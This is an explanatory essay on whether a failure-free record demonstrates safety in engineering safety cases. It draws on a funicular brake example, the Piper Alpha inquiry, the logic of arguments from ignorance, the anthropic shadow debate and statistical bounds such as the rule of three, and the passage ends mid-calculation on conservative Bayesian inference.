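# Burden of proof in safety cases: absence of observed failure and demonstrated safety under realistic conditions

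## The question and the terms it needs

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Operators and manufacturers write them, usually for a regulator. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed the practice in six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. More recently, researchers have proposed safety cases for AI models. These fields share an old dispute about systems with no known failures. Some people think a long record without known failures is good grounds for calling a system safe. Others hold that safety has not been shown until the system has worked under the conditions that matter. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about who must gather more of it.

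### A brake that has stood idle for thirty years

Suppose a funicular railway hauls a car up a steep hillside on a steel cable. A backup brake under the car is there only to clamp the rail if the cable breaks. In the thirty years since the railway installed the brake, the cable has never broken, so the brake has never clamped. An inspector now asks the manager why passengers should rely on the brake.

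The manager answers that the backup brake has never failed, and he has other reasons to trust it. It comes from a good maker, and other railways use the same design. In thirty years of daily running, it has never clamped when it shouldn't, a fault that would throw passengers across the car at speed. Mechanics look at it every spring and have reported no problems. Testing it by releasing a full car on the steepest stretch might wreck the car or bend the rail. Fitting a new model would exchange a device with a long history for one with none. He also argues that no test reproduces every situation, so everyone who calls a machine safe is relying on experience at some point. He adds that if the inspector thinks something is wrong with the brake, she should say what it is.

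The inspector answers that nobody has ever shown the brake to work. In thirty years it has never had to stop a car, so it has had no chance to fail. A brake that rusted solid in its second year would have the same record. Grease hardens and springs lose tension over time, and the railway now runs a heavier car than the maker planned for. She can't say what is wrong with the brake without a test, and the manager has the keys, the drawings and the car needed to run one. If he is mistaken, the harm will fall on the passengers, who haven't been asked whether they accept the risk.

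Neither has said anything false. The manager has a failure-free record, meaning a stated amount of operation or testing in which nobody observed a failure. The record has to specify what kind of operation or testing it counts. Thirty years of the car going up and down are thirty years of work for the cable and thirty years without the brake clamping without cause, but they do not yet include any record of the brake stopping a runaway car.

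### Four things that "no failure observed" can mean

Engineers distinguish a fault, which is a defect in the system, from a failure, which is what happens when the defect takes effect. In *The SHIP Safety Case Approach*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1995) explain that a program with a defect may run correctly most of the time, until some input triggers the defect. Whether anyone notices depends as much on the inputs as on the defect. If the inputs never reach the defect, its "perceived size", as they call it, is zero. They thought the same model would apply to machinery, except that physical parts also develop faults through wear or stress.

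A system can therefore be faulty for years without failing, and an observer who reports no failures may be describing any of four situations.

Nobody may have tested anything. For its main job, the funicular brake is in this position.

A test may show no failure because it could not have revealed one. Suppose that each spring the mechanics clamp the brake on an empty car standing on level, dry track in the station. The brake holds every time, but one with badly worn pads would hold too, because an empty car on level track hardly pulls on it. The test differs too much from the operating conditions, meaning the loads, inputs, users and surroundings present in real use, and how often each occurs. Bishop and Bloomfield warn that a change in the pattern of inputs could radically alter how often a system fails, even if the system itself stays the same.

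Failures may have happened without anyone recording them. The brake may have slipped during a check twelve years ago, and the mechanic may have tightened a bolt without reporting it. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are especially likely to go unrecorded, because no injury or damage forces anyone to write a report.

Or the brake may have passed a searching test, meaning one that a bad brake would probably have failed. For example, testers might release the cable with a full car on the steepest stretch and a wet rail. The inspector is asking for this kind of test. Operators of equipment that normally stands idle often carry out a proof test, a periodic test meant to reveal faults that go unnoticed while the equipment is idle. How searching a proof test is depends on how much of the real job the testers reproduce.

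A logbook entry of "no failures" is consistent with all four situations. A reader cannot tell which one applies without finding out what the mechanics did and what they would have written down.

### Acceptable risk, and equipment that waits

In this field, "safe" means having acceptably low risk in a stated use, not being free of all risk. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) gives the usual reasons. Absolute safety is unattainable, so a safety case can only aim to convince someone that a system is safe enough, measured against some notion of tolerable risk. The argument also needs a context, because almost any object is dangerous in the wrong use. Kelly illustrates this by inviting the reader to try arguing that an ordinary house brick is safe. Similarly, evidence that a railway brake is safe for forty passengers in summer does not show that it is safe for sixty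 passengers on an icy rail.

Industries differ on how low a risk must be to be acceptable, which is a separate question. British law often requires risks to be as low as is "reasonably practicable". Barrell, who ran the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of safety at work, explains the phrase in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992). An operator may weigh the risk against the time, trouble, cost and physical difficulty of avoiding it. If these are so far out of proportion to the risk that it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to bear them, the operator need not reduce the risk further.

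The cable and the brake also need different measures of reliability. The cable is in continuous use, carrying the car whenever it moves, so a weakness has a chance to show itself every day, and it makes sense to ask how often the cable fails per hour or per year of use. The brake acts only on a demand, which is an occasion that requires a protective system to act. Between demands, a sound brake and a useless one look the same from the outside. The relevant measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the brake does not work when needed, and years in service do not measure this directly. Plenty of equipment falls between the two. The car's ordinary service brake works gently at every stop and has a long record of doing so, but it may never have had to make an emergency stop at full speed, which is a different kind of demand.

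### What a safety case contains

Bishop and Bloomfield define a safety case as written evidence that supports a valid and persuasive argument for calling a system "adequately safe for a given application in a given environment". Its basic parts are a claim about the system, the evidence, and an argument that leads from the evidence to the claim. For the funicular, a very small one might run:

Claim: if the cable parts, the backup brake will stop a full car anywhere on the line.

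The argument is that the steepest stretch in the wet is the hardest case for the brake, so a brake that stops a full car there will stop one elsewhere, provided nobody has altered it and it has not deteriorated since.

Evidence: last month engineers released a full car on the steepest stretch, on a wet rail, and the brake stopped it.

If the claim stays the same but the evidence becomes "thirty years without a failure", the argument must change to something like "a brake that has given no trouble for thirty years will work when the cable parts". The manager and the inspector agree on the evidence but disagree about this argument. Writing out all three lines makes the argument visible, so that somebody can challenge it. Kelly, who had reviewed many real safety cases, complains that their writers often neglect the argument, supplying hundreds of pages of analysis and leaving the reader to guess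 how any of it relates to safety.

A failure-free record is a recognised form of evidence. Bishop and Bloomfield list field experience as one of three main sources of evidence, along with the design and how the developers worked. They accept one form of argument that treats the whole system as a black box and estimates its rate of dangerous failure from past experience or extensive reliability testing. They also suggest building a case from two separate chains of argument, each sufficient alone and sharing no assumptions, so that a single mistake does not invalidate the whole case. Real safety cases have many layers of claims, each supported by smaller claims. Engineers have devised diagrams to set them out, and the method has critics.

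### Piper Alpha and the offshore duty

Safety cases developed in the nuclear industry, and by the mid-1980s British rules required onshore chemical plants to produce written reports on their major hazards. The duty on offshore operators resulted from the explosions and fire that destroyed Piper Alpha, Occidental's North Sea oil platform, on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which the American Center for Chemical Process Safety condensed from the public inquiry's report, gives the most likely cause. Staff restarted a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its relief valve and left a loosely fitted blank in its place. The blank leaked, and the escaping vapour ignited.

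Parts of the case history read like illustrations of the four situations. The platform had held no full-scale shutdown drill in the three years before the explosion. The night shift should have learned about the missing valve through the permit system. The lead safety operator, who monitored that system, reported no problems, and managers took the absence of bad reports to mean that all was well. In practice, staff commonly left out signatures and gas-test results. Managers had some warning, because the company had earlier pleaded guilty in a case over a worker's death in which a fault in the permit system played a part. The equipment also failed at least one searching test. In May 1988, a check of the sprinklers in the module where the fires later burned worst found about half the heads blocked. Work on replacing the pipes was behind schedule.

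On the night of the explosion, the sprinklers had no water anyway. Staff had switched the diesel fire pumps to manual to protect divers in the sea nearby, and after the explosion nobody could reach the pumps to start them. In a House of Commons debate, the opposition's Frank Dobson listed the pumps among the inquiry's findings, along with life rafts that would not inflate (Hansard, 1990).

Lord Cullen, the judge who chaired the inquiry, published his report on 12 November 1990. The Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, told the Commons that day that Cullen had found senior management too easily satisfied that safety was being maintained. The report made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in full in Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that regulations should require the operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. Wakeham immediately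 accepted the conclusions, including the proposal that no new installation should start work until the regulator had accepted its case. Sujan and colleagues report that Cullen thought a safety case should first of all assure the operators themselves that they had been systematic and thorough.

This reversed the older arrangement Kelly describes, in which operators claimed safety by meeting the regulator's detailed requirements. Now they had to produce the argument themselves. Barrell adds that reports for onshore chemical plants only had to give certain information, whereas an offshore safety case had to demonstrate that the arrangements for safe operation were adequate. The *Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* mostly came into force on 31 May 1993, and Baily (1996), in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, dates the end of their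 introduction to November 1995. The current regulations, the UK government's *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, keep the central rule. The operator of a production platform must normally submit its safety case at least six months before starting work, and may not start until the authority has accepted it. If the authority later suspends the case, the platform must stop operating.

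### Burden and standard of proof

A rule like this specifies in advance what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Lawyers have two terms for what it must specify.

The burden of proof is the duty to establish a claim. If the evidence falls short, the decision goes against whoever bears that duty.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden of proof. An English civil court, for example, asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal court requires much stronger evidence.

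Offshore, the operator bears the burden of proof. Barrell says explicitly that, for reasonable practicability, the company must show it has taken all the measures the law expects. He is vaguer about the standard of proof. He promises that HSE will be responsive to an operator with a "convincing case" about the refuges where crews wait out a fire, which leaves open how much it takes to convince HSE.

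The standard of proof is different from the level of acceptable risk, though the two are easy to confuse. The manager and the inspector could agree on how reliable a backup brake ought to be and still differ over how sure they need to be that this one is that reliable. Even if they agreed on both, they would still not know what to do while the evidence is thin. That depends on who bears the burden of proof. The car stays in the station until the manager shows that the brake works if the burden is his, but keeps running until the inspector finds something wrong if it is hers. Theories of the burden of proof disagree about which of them should have to produce evidence first.

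## When the absence of failures is evidence of safety

The funicular manager ended by telling the inspector that if she thought something was wrong with the brake, she should say what it was. But the brake's condition doesn't depend on whether she can name a fault. John Locke described this kind of demand in 1690 in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, where he listed ways people win assent or silence an opponent. One way is to demand that the opponent either accept the proof offered or produce a better one. Locke called this the *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, the argument from ignorance, and thought it did nothing to establish the truth.

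Modern textbooks use the name more broadly, for any argument that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false. "The brake is sound, because nobody has found a fault in it" fits that description, but so does a good deal of sensible reasoning. For example, a mechanic might check every metre of a cable for broken strands, see none and conclude that there are none. Irving Copi made an exception for such cases in his textbook *Introduction to Logic* (1953). He wrote that if qualified investigators could have been expected to discover evidence of an event, their failure to discover any is a good reason to think it did not happen.

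Douglas Walton's *Arguments from Ignorance* (1996) sets out the reasoning in three steps: if the claim were true, we would know it by now; we do not know it; so the claim is false, at least until a further search finds evidence for it. The argument depends almost entirely on the first premise, which people tend to leave unstated. The manager's argument requires that if the brake were faulty, we would know. That is false because the brake sits idle, though the same premise is plausible for the cable, which works every day.

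The usual warning in medicine is that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which Altman and Bland (1995) used as the title of a paper on clinical trials. By convention, researchers call a result "not significant" when its P value, the chance of a difference at least that large if the treatment did nothing, is above 5%. Readers then take "not significant" to mean "no effect". In *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, Altman and Bland (2004) described a trial whose researchers concluded that removing the adenoids was not effective against repeated ear infections. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, included an 18% absolute reduction in risk, so the trial was too small to rule out a benefit of that size.

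The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is too strong if taken literally, because a negative result can still be informative. Martin Burton, writing for the British branch of Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, points out that researchers conclude a treatment "does not work" when they have large numbers of patients and no detectable difference, since any remaining effect would be trivially small.

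### Why a clean result must count for something

Sober (2009), in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, used the Law of Likelihood to assess the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Under this law, evidence favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. In his main example, if finding a fossil midway in form between two living species would support their having a common ancestor, then failing to find one supports their having no common ancestor. That support may be very slight, because few animals leave fossils and people have dug up few of those.

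The general result takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose engineers are about to test the brake. Write P(safe) for the probability that it is safe as things stand, P(safe | failure) for the probability once they have seen it fail, and P(safe | no failure) for the probability once they have seen it pass. The test will end one way or the other, so the present probability is an average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely each result is:

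P(safe) = P(failure) × P(safe | failure) + P(no failure) × P(safe | no failure)

An average lies between the numbers that go into it. If a failure would put the probability of safety below its present value, a pass must put it above. The only exceptions are cases where one of the results was certain in advance. Rearranging the equation gives the size of the gain:

P(safe | no failure) − P(safe) = [P(failure) ÷ P(no failure)] × [P(safe) − P(safe | failure)]

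The last bracket is how much confidence would have fallen if the test had shown a failure. The bracket before it is the odds, before the test, of seeing a failure. If a failure was very unlikely to show up even in a bad brake, seeing none adds very little confidence.

This applies to both the inspector and the manager. If a slip would have alarmed the inspector, she must count a pass as some evidence that the brake is safe, unless every brake passes the test. If the manager would have explained away a slip (the rail was damp, the mechanic was new), then the last bracket is zero for him, and a pass gives him no evidence of safety.

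### A searching test and an easy one

Suppose the inspector starts with even odds that the brake is safe, and that a safe brake always passes. One test catches an unsafe brake 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass is its probability if the brake is safe divided by its probability if the brake is unsafe, which is 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives odds of 10 to 1 in favour of safety after a pass. An easier test catches an unsafe brake only 5% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05.

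| Chance that the test catches an unsafe brake | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability that the brake is unsafe, after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 5% | 1.05 | 49% |
| 0% | 1 | 50% |

The bottom row describes the backup brake's thirty idle years.

Poor record-keeping weakens the evidence from even a good test. Suppose an unsafe brake slips in 90% of tests and a safe one never slips, but mechanics record only half of the slips. An unsafe brake then has a 55% chance of leaving a clean logbook after one test. For a reader who initially thought the brake was as likely to be unsafe as safe, a clean logbook should lower the probability that it is unsafe only from 50% to about 35%. Staff who log near misses as successes weaken the evidence in a similar way.

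The conclusion also depends on what the inspector believed before the test. An inspector who was 90% sure that the brake was unsafe would still think there was about a 47% chance that it was unsafe after it passed the searching test. Two people can therefore agree on how strong a test's evidence is and still disagree about whether the brake is safe.

Psychologists have used the same reasoning to explain why some arguments from ignorance are reasonable. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" and "this drug is safe, because the trials found no harm" have the same form. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, concluded that the bad examples fail because of their content. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, developed this into a general theory of how an argument's strength depends on its content.

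Oaksford and Hahn's *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (2004) had earlier tested whether people judge such arguments in roughly this way. Participants read short dialogues in which one person tried to persuade another that a drug did, or did not, have side effects. The dialogues varied in how strongly the listener already believed the conclusion and in whether the speaker cited one experiment or fifty. Participants rated how convinced the listener should be, and their ratings rose with the number of experiments and with the listener's prior belief. They accepted arguments from negative findings but rated them weaker than arguments from positive ones.

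We need the algebra to prove that the reasoning is sound, because judgements like these cannot. But that last preference is often right. In the easy test, a single slip would show that the brake is unsafe, while a pass lowers the probability that it is unsafe by little more than one percentage point.

Brewer, a philosopher of science, thinks the probabilistic account leaves out one way scientists use missing evidence. *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* takes the account to be that absence counts when researchers had high expectations of finding something. Researchers who study the deep past seldom have such expectations, yet they still argue from missing traces. Brewer thinks they do so because the argument gives them a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses, such as whether a trace would have survived. This objection applies to a version of the account that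 sets a threshold for expectations. The proof above sets no threshold, so absence can still count as weak evidence when expectations are low. Still, Brewer describes a sensible way to use a log that shows no failures, which is to investigate whether a failure would have been recorded.

### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues that evidence for a claim must do more than raise its probability. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she holds that data are no evidence for a claim if the method that produced them had little or no chance of finding the claim's flaws if there were any. She calls this "bad evidence, no test". A claim is supported only if it passes a severe test, one that would very probably have gone worse for the claim if it were false. In the funicular example, "the brake is safe" passes the searching test with a severity of 0.9 and the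 easy one with a severity of 0.05.

Mayo and a Bayesian, someone who measures evidence by changes in probability, largely agree about the searching test but disagree about the easy one. The Bayesian counts passing the easy test as weak evidence, as the proof requires. Mayo accepts the algebra but doesn't count the pass as evidence at all, because she denies that every increase in a claim's probability is evidence for it.

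A Bayesian can object that treating the easy pass as worth nothing throws information away, and that nobody can say what detection rate, between 5% and 90%, makes a test count. In practice, ignoring the easy pass loses very little, because engineers rarely know such rates to within a few percentage points, and an error of that size can remove its value as evidence. The likelihood ratio of 1.05 assumed that a safe brake always passes. If safe brakes also slip in 5% of tests, perhaps because of a greasy patch on the station rail, the ratio falls to exactly 1 and the pass is no evidence of safety. The same correction lowers the searching test's ratio only from 10 to 9.5.

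The disagreement matters more when there are many easy passes. If each spring check had an independent 5% chance of exposing an unsafe brake, thirty passes would cut the probability that the brake is unsafe from 50% to about 18%, and forty-five would lower it as much as one pass in the searching test. Mayo could accept this too, by treating the whole series as one test with a good chance of finding the fault. But the checks are not independent, because the mechanics repeat the same easy one every spring, and worn pads that pass it one year would probably pass it the next. In the worst case, thirty passes provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 49%. Anyone who wants to turn a long record into a numerical limit on the failure rate must first account for this dependence.

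Mayo also distinguishes how probable a claim is from how well it has been tested. Suppose 99% of brakes from this maker are sound. After this brake passes the easy test, a Bayesian will correctly say that it is very probably sound, but almost all of that confidence comes from the maker's other brakes rather than the test. If a safety case reports only the final probability, readers can't see this. If the figure for the other brakes is out of date or comes from a lighter car, they can't tell how much to lower their confidence.

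### Failures that leave nobody to record them

All this assumes that someone would be alive to see a failure, but some failures would leave no survivors. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that a clean record is misleading in such cases. Scientists estimate the risk from asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions partly by counting past ones, but nobody would be left to count on a planet where such an event had wiped out its observers. Observers on dangerous and quiet planets alike will therefore find a past that did not kill them, and the "shadow" is the set of histories that no one could survive to find.

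Ćirković and colleagues' simplest model covers a single period of a million years. During that period, an eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra some 74,000 years ago, has a probability P of occurring, and humanity has a probability Q of surviving it. Given that humans exist today, the probability that the eruption happened is PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ). If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 1/11, or about 9%. Someone who took that 9% as the real risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier the event, the larger the factor, and for events that nobody could survive it has no limit. The paper concludes that historical estimates for such events deserve no confidence.

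Ćirković and colleagues apply this to a safety argument made in 1983 by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees. Hut and Rees considered whether a particle collider might set off a collapse of the vacuum, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything in its path. They answered that cosmic rays, some far more energetic than anything a collider could produce, had been striking the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years without causing one. Ćirković and colleagues say this should provide no comfort, since nobody could have observed the other outcome. They find the same mistake in the 2008 safety review of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva.

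Their remedy is to use evidence that does not depend on the Earth having survived, such as astronomers' counts of nearby stars. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) uses the date of the Earth's formation. If catastrophes that sterilise whole regions of space were frequent, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe reached them, but the Earth formed rather late. Ćirković and colleagues cite a resulting limit of less than one vacuum collapse per billion years in the volume of our galaxy.

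### The case against the anthropic shadow

Philosophers had already argued over a smaller version of the problem. A line of marksmen fires at a prisoner, who finds himself alive and concludes that they meant to miss. Sober once held that the prisoner could not draw this conclusion, because he could never have observed himself dead. Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, replied that such a rule would forbid plainly correct inferences. He traced the error to treating the prisoner's survival as background knowledge. The prisoner can learn nothing from his survival if he assumes it from the start, but he had no grounds to assume it when the order to fire came. By 2009 Sober had changed his mind about the firing squad.

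*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) gives the fullest reply to Ćirković and colleagues. It describes a man who tosses a coin many times to estimate how often it lands heads. Whenever his dog sees heads, there is a known chance that she barks, but she never does. Her silence doesn't change his estimate, because once he has counted the heads, the chance that she stays quiet depends only on that count, not on the coin's bias. In the analogy, heads are eruptions and barks are fatal eruptions. Jill, an imaginary Martian who has studied the Earth's history, is in the coin-tosser's position. She could have discovered that an eruption had killed everyone, but she found that none had. Her estimate of the eruption rate should be close to the frequency she sees.

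Jack, on Earth, could not have made that discovery. But he and Jill know the same history, and each knows that both of them exist. Their evidence differs only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no way for that to be relevant to volcanoes. So Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill.

The factor of 5.5 applies when Jack already knows the chance of an eruption: if it is one in two per period, he should expect to find traces of eruptions in only about one period in eleven. But if he finds traces in one period in eleven, he shouldn't therefore infer a chance of one in two, because life seldom lasts long at that rate. With Q at 0.1, life has about a 43% chance of surviving ten periods if eruptions come once in eleven periods, and about a 0.25% chance if they come in every other one. Thomas says that Ćirković and colleagues overlook long survival as evidence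 about the risk, and that including it cancels the effect of seeing only histories that life survived. For events that nobody survives, Jack should treat a long clean record like a long run of tails from a coin, and conclude that the chance of such an event is close to zero.

Thomas finds the same omission in a 2019 estimate of humanity's natural extinction risk by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall. On a simple model, surviving for 200,000 years is about a million times more likely if the annual risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. They worried that this survival would be uninformative if a species needs most of that time to produce members who can study its past. Thomas replies that they treat the emergence of such members as background information, when it is part of the evidence. Counting it as evidence restores the million-to-one ratio.

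Thomas acknowledges that one of his assumptions is open to challenge, namely that people should match their confidence to the known chances in the ordinary way even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. On some views, they should do this matching at an imagined earlier stage, before they know who they are. Learning "I am Jacob" then favours worlds with fewer people, and the calculation changes for both Jill and Jack. Thomas thinks it would be odd to let everyday reasoning about coins depend on what people should believe in such a strange situation. That seems right, and it leaves little support for the anthropic shadow. Hut and Rees were then entitled to count the Earth's survival as evidence that colliders are safe, though they still needed to show that collisions in a machine are similar enough to those in nature.

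Ordinary survivorship bias is still a danger, and engineers encounter it far more often than world-ending risks. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned nothing about the diet, because he would have found ten such people even if it were unhealthy. He would have learned a great deal if he had picked ten people on the diet at random when they were young and all of them had reached a hundred. The funicular manager said that other railways use the same brake. If he found them by calling railways still in business, he will have missed any that closed after a brake failed. He should start from the maker's list of everyone who ever bought the brake and find the railways on it whose cable has broken.

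## How much safety a failure-free record can show

Suppose the railway runs the test the inspector asked for thirty times. Each time, engineers release a full car on the steepest stretch, on a wet rail, and the brake stops it. The inspector can now calculate how unreliable the brake might still be, which she couldn't do from thirty years in which it never had to work.

### The rule of three

Let p be the brake's probability of failure on demand. The brake passes one test with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, it passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The inspector looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

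(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). After thirty stops without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability p is about 3/30, or one failure in ten stops. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6.

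As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, "95% confidence" here means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. Much like Mayo's severity, it measures how likely the tests were to expose a bad brake. It is not a 95% probability that this brake's failure rate is below the limit. That probability would also depend on what the inspector believed before the tests.

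The rule assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that for a given p, passing one does not change the chance of passing the next. It also assumes that p stays the same during and after the tests, which rules out wear, repairs, software updates and any important change in operating conditions.

After a catastrophic failure, engineers normally redesign the system, and the old data no longer describe it. In practice they therefore collect only data without catastrophic failures, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018). Restarting the count after each repair assumes that the repair worked. In 1997, Bev Littlewood and David Wright proposed a more cautious rule that keeps the failure in the record and assumes the repair changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian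 Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reproduces some of the resulting figures, in which a claim that needs 4,602 demands with no failures needs 9,229 in total with one failure and 13,855 with two.

### From one in a thousand to one in a billion

The same calculation gives the length of record needed for any target.

| Claim | Failure-free record for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
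|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 10 demands | 29 demands | 44 demands |
| At most 1 in 1,000 demands | about 3,000 demands | about 4,600 demands |
| At most 1 in 10,000 demands | about 30,000 demands | about 46,000 demands |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | about 420 million miles |
| At most 1 failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

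Engineers can realistically run a few thousand tests. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, the target was one failure in 1,000 demands for the software-based primary protection system and one in 10,000 for the hardwired secondary system (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). About 4,600 simulated demands without a failure would support the software's target at 99% confidence. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, tabulates such figures in an annex. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also includes the caveat that these methods can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

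Civil aviation has a far harder target. American and European rules require catastrophic failures to be so rare that nobody expects one in the operational life of an aircraft type, which regulators interpret as a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. The three billion failure-free hours needed to support that figure would take one test computer about 340,000 years, or a thousand computers running day and night about 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that it was infeasible to quantify the reliability of life-critical software at this level. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements of this kind also prompted their 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

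A system can be much worse than required and still pass any feasible test. Software that fails once in ten million hours is a hundred times worse than the aviation target, but it has a 90% chance of getting through a million-hour test without failing.

According to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Western aviation regulators ask developers to show that they followed high-quality practices, rather than to demonstrate statistically that design faults are rare enough. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good production and for independent checks, including statistical testing. It can ask for statistical testing because a nuclear plant has several layers of protection, so no single layer has to meet an extreme target.

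### Driverless cars

The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used this rate in *Driving to Safety* (2016) to calculate that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Once deaths occur, the required distance grows much longer. Zhao and colleagues give RAND's figure for showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers as about 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths expected over that distance.

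By 2020 Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. Average American drivers would have had about an 80% chance of covering that distance without a death. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* of 56.7 million miles with no human driver, and found substantially fewer injury crashes than human benchmarks would predict. That record is still short for judging deaths, because at the 2013 U.S. death rate one would expect only about 0.6 deaths over that distance, with about a 54% chance of none.

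Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so a fleet's record can demonstrate a low rate of injury crashes long before it provides much evidence about deaths. Extending the result to deaths requires assuming what share of crashes are fatal. The crashes that software fails to avoid may differ from the ones people fail to avoid, and a few very severe ones could change that share. Companies also count disengagements, when a human takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues think the trend in disengagements is useful for planning a test programme but unsuitable for making safety decisions.

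### What a clean record predicts

Passengers care less about a limit on the failure rate than about whether the system will get through their next journey or the next year. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if the record is the only evidence, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has about an even chance of running for another t hours without one.

To derive this, suppose the system fails at a constant but unknown rate r per hour. It then survives t hours with probability e^(−rt). Someone with no other knowledge might treat every value of r as equally likely at the start. The probability of surviving a further s hours is then an average over all values of r, each weighted by how probable it makes the record. With both integrals running from zero to infinity, this is

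P(survive s more hours | t hours without failure) = ∫ e^(−r(t + s)) dr ÷ ∫ e^(−rt) dr = t ÷ (t + s)

If s equals t, the chance of survival is one half. For a 95% chance, s can be only one nineteenth of t. On this reasoning, the funicular's thirty years without a broken cable justify 95% confidence that no cable will break in about the next nineteen months.

A similar formula applies to demands. If every probability of failure were equally likely beforehand, 4,602 successful demands would, by Salako and Muhammad's figures, give a 99% chance of handling the next 46 without failure, a 90% chance for the next 500, and an 82% chance for the next 1,000.

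But "no other knowledge" can be represented in more than one way. Someone who treats every probability of failure on demand as equally likely is 90% sure that the system fails more than one time in ten, which few people would believe of a nuclear protection system. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to low rates and raises the chance of surviving another t hours from 50% to 71%. The 50% figure is therefore a rule of thumb. Under both assumptions, though, a clean record supports predictions only about a future of roughly its own length or less, so confidence about a future a thousand times longer has to come from something other than the record.

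### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors usually know something beyond the record, such as how carefully the developers worked or how similar systems have performed. Bayesian methods can combine this knowledge with the record, but they ordinarily require a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates. Few people hold such detailed beliefs. If an assessor invents the missing details and the record contains no failures to correct them, the invented details can determine the conclusion.

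Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, introduced a way round this, now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, then calculates the least favourable result consistent with them. Zhao and colleagues apply the method to a driverless car that its makers want to be a hundred times safer than a human driver.

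The assessor starts out 90% confident, based on simulations and checks on the car's safety monitors, that the makers have met their target of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. She does not specify how the other 10% of her belief is spread.

She then looks for the worst prior distribution that fits her belief. The claim is that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. With no deaths in the record, the worst prior puts the 90% exactly at the makers' target, the highest rate her belief allows. It puts the 10% just above the human rate, where the claim is false but the car is as likely as possible to avoid deaths. A clean record would count more quickly against higher death rates.

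Finally she updates this prior on the record. Write g for the makers' target per mile and h for the human rate. After n miles without a death,

confidence = 0.9(1 − g)^n ÷ [0.9(1 − g)^n + 0.1(1 − h)^n]

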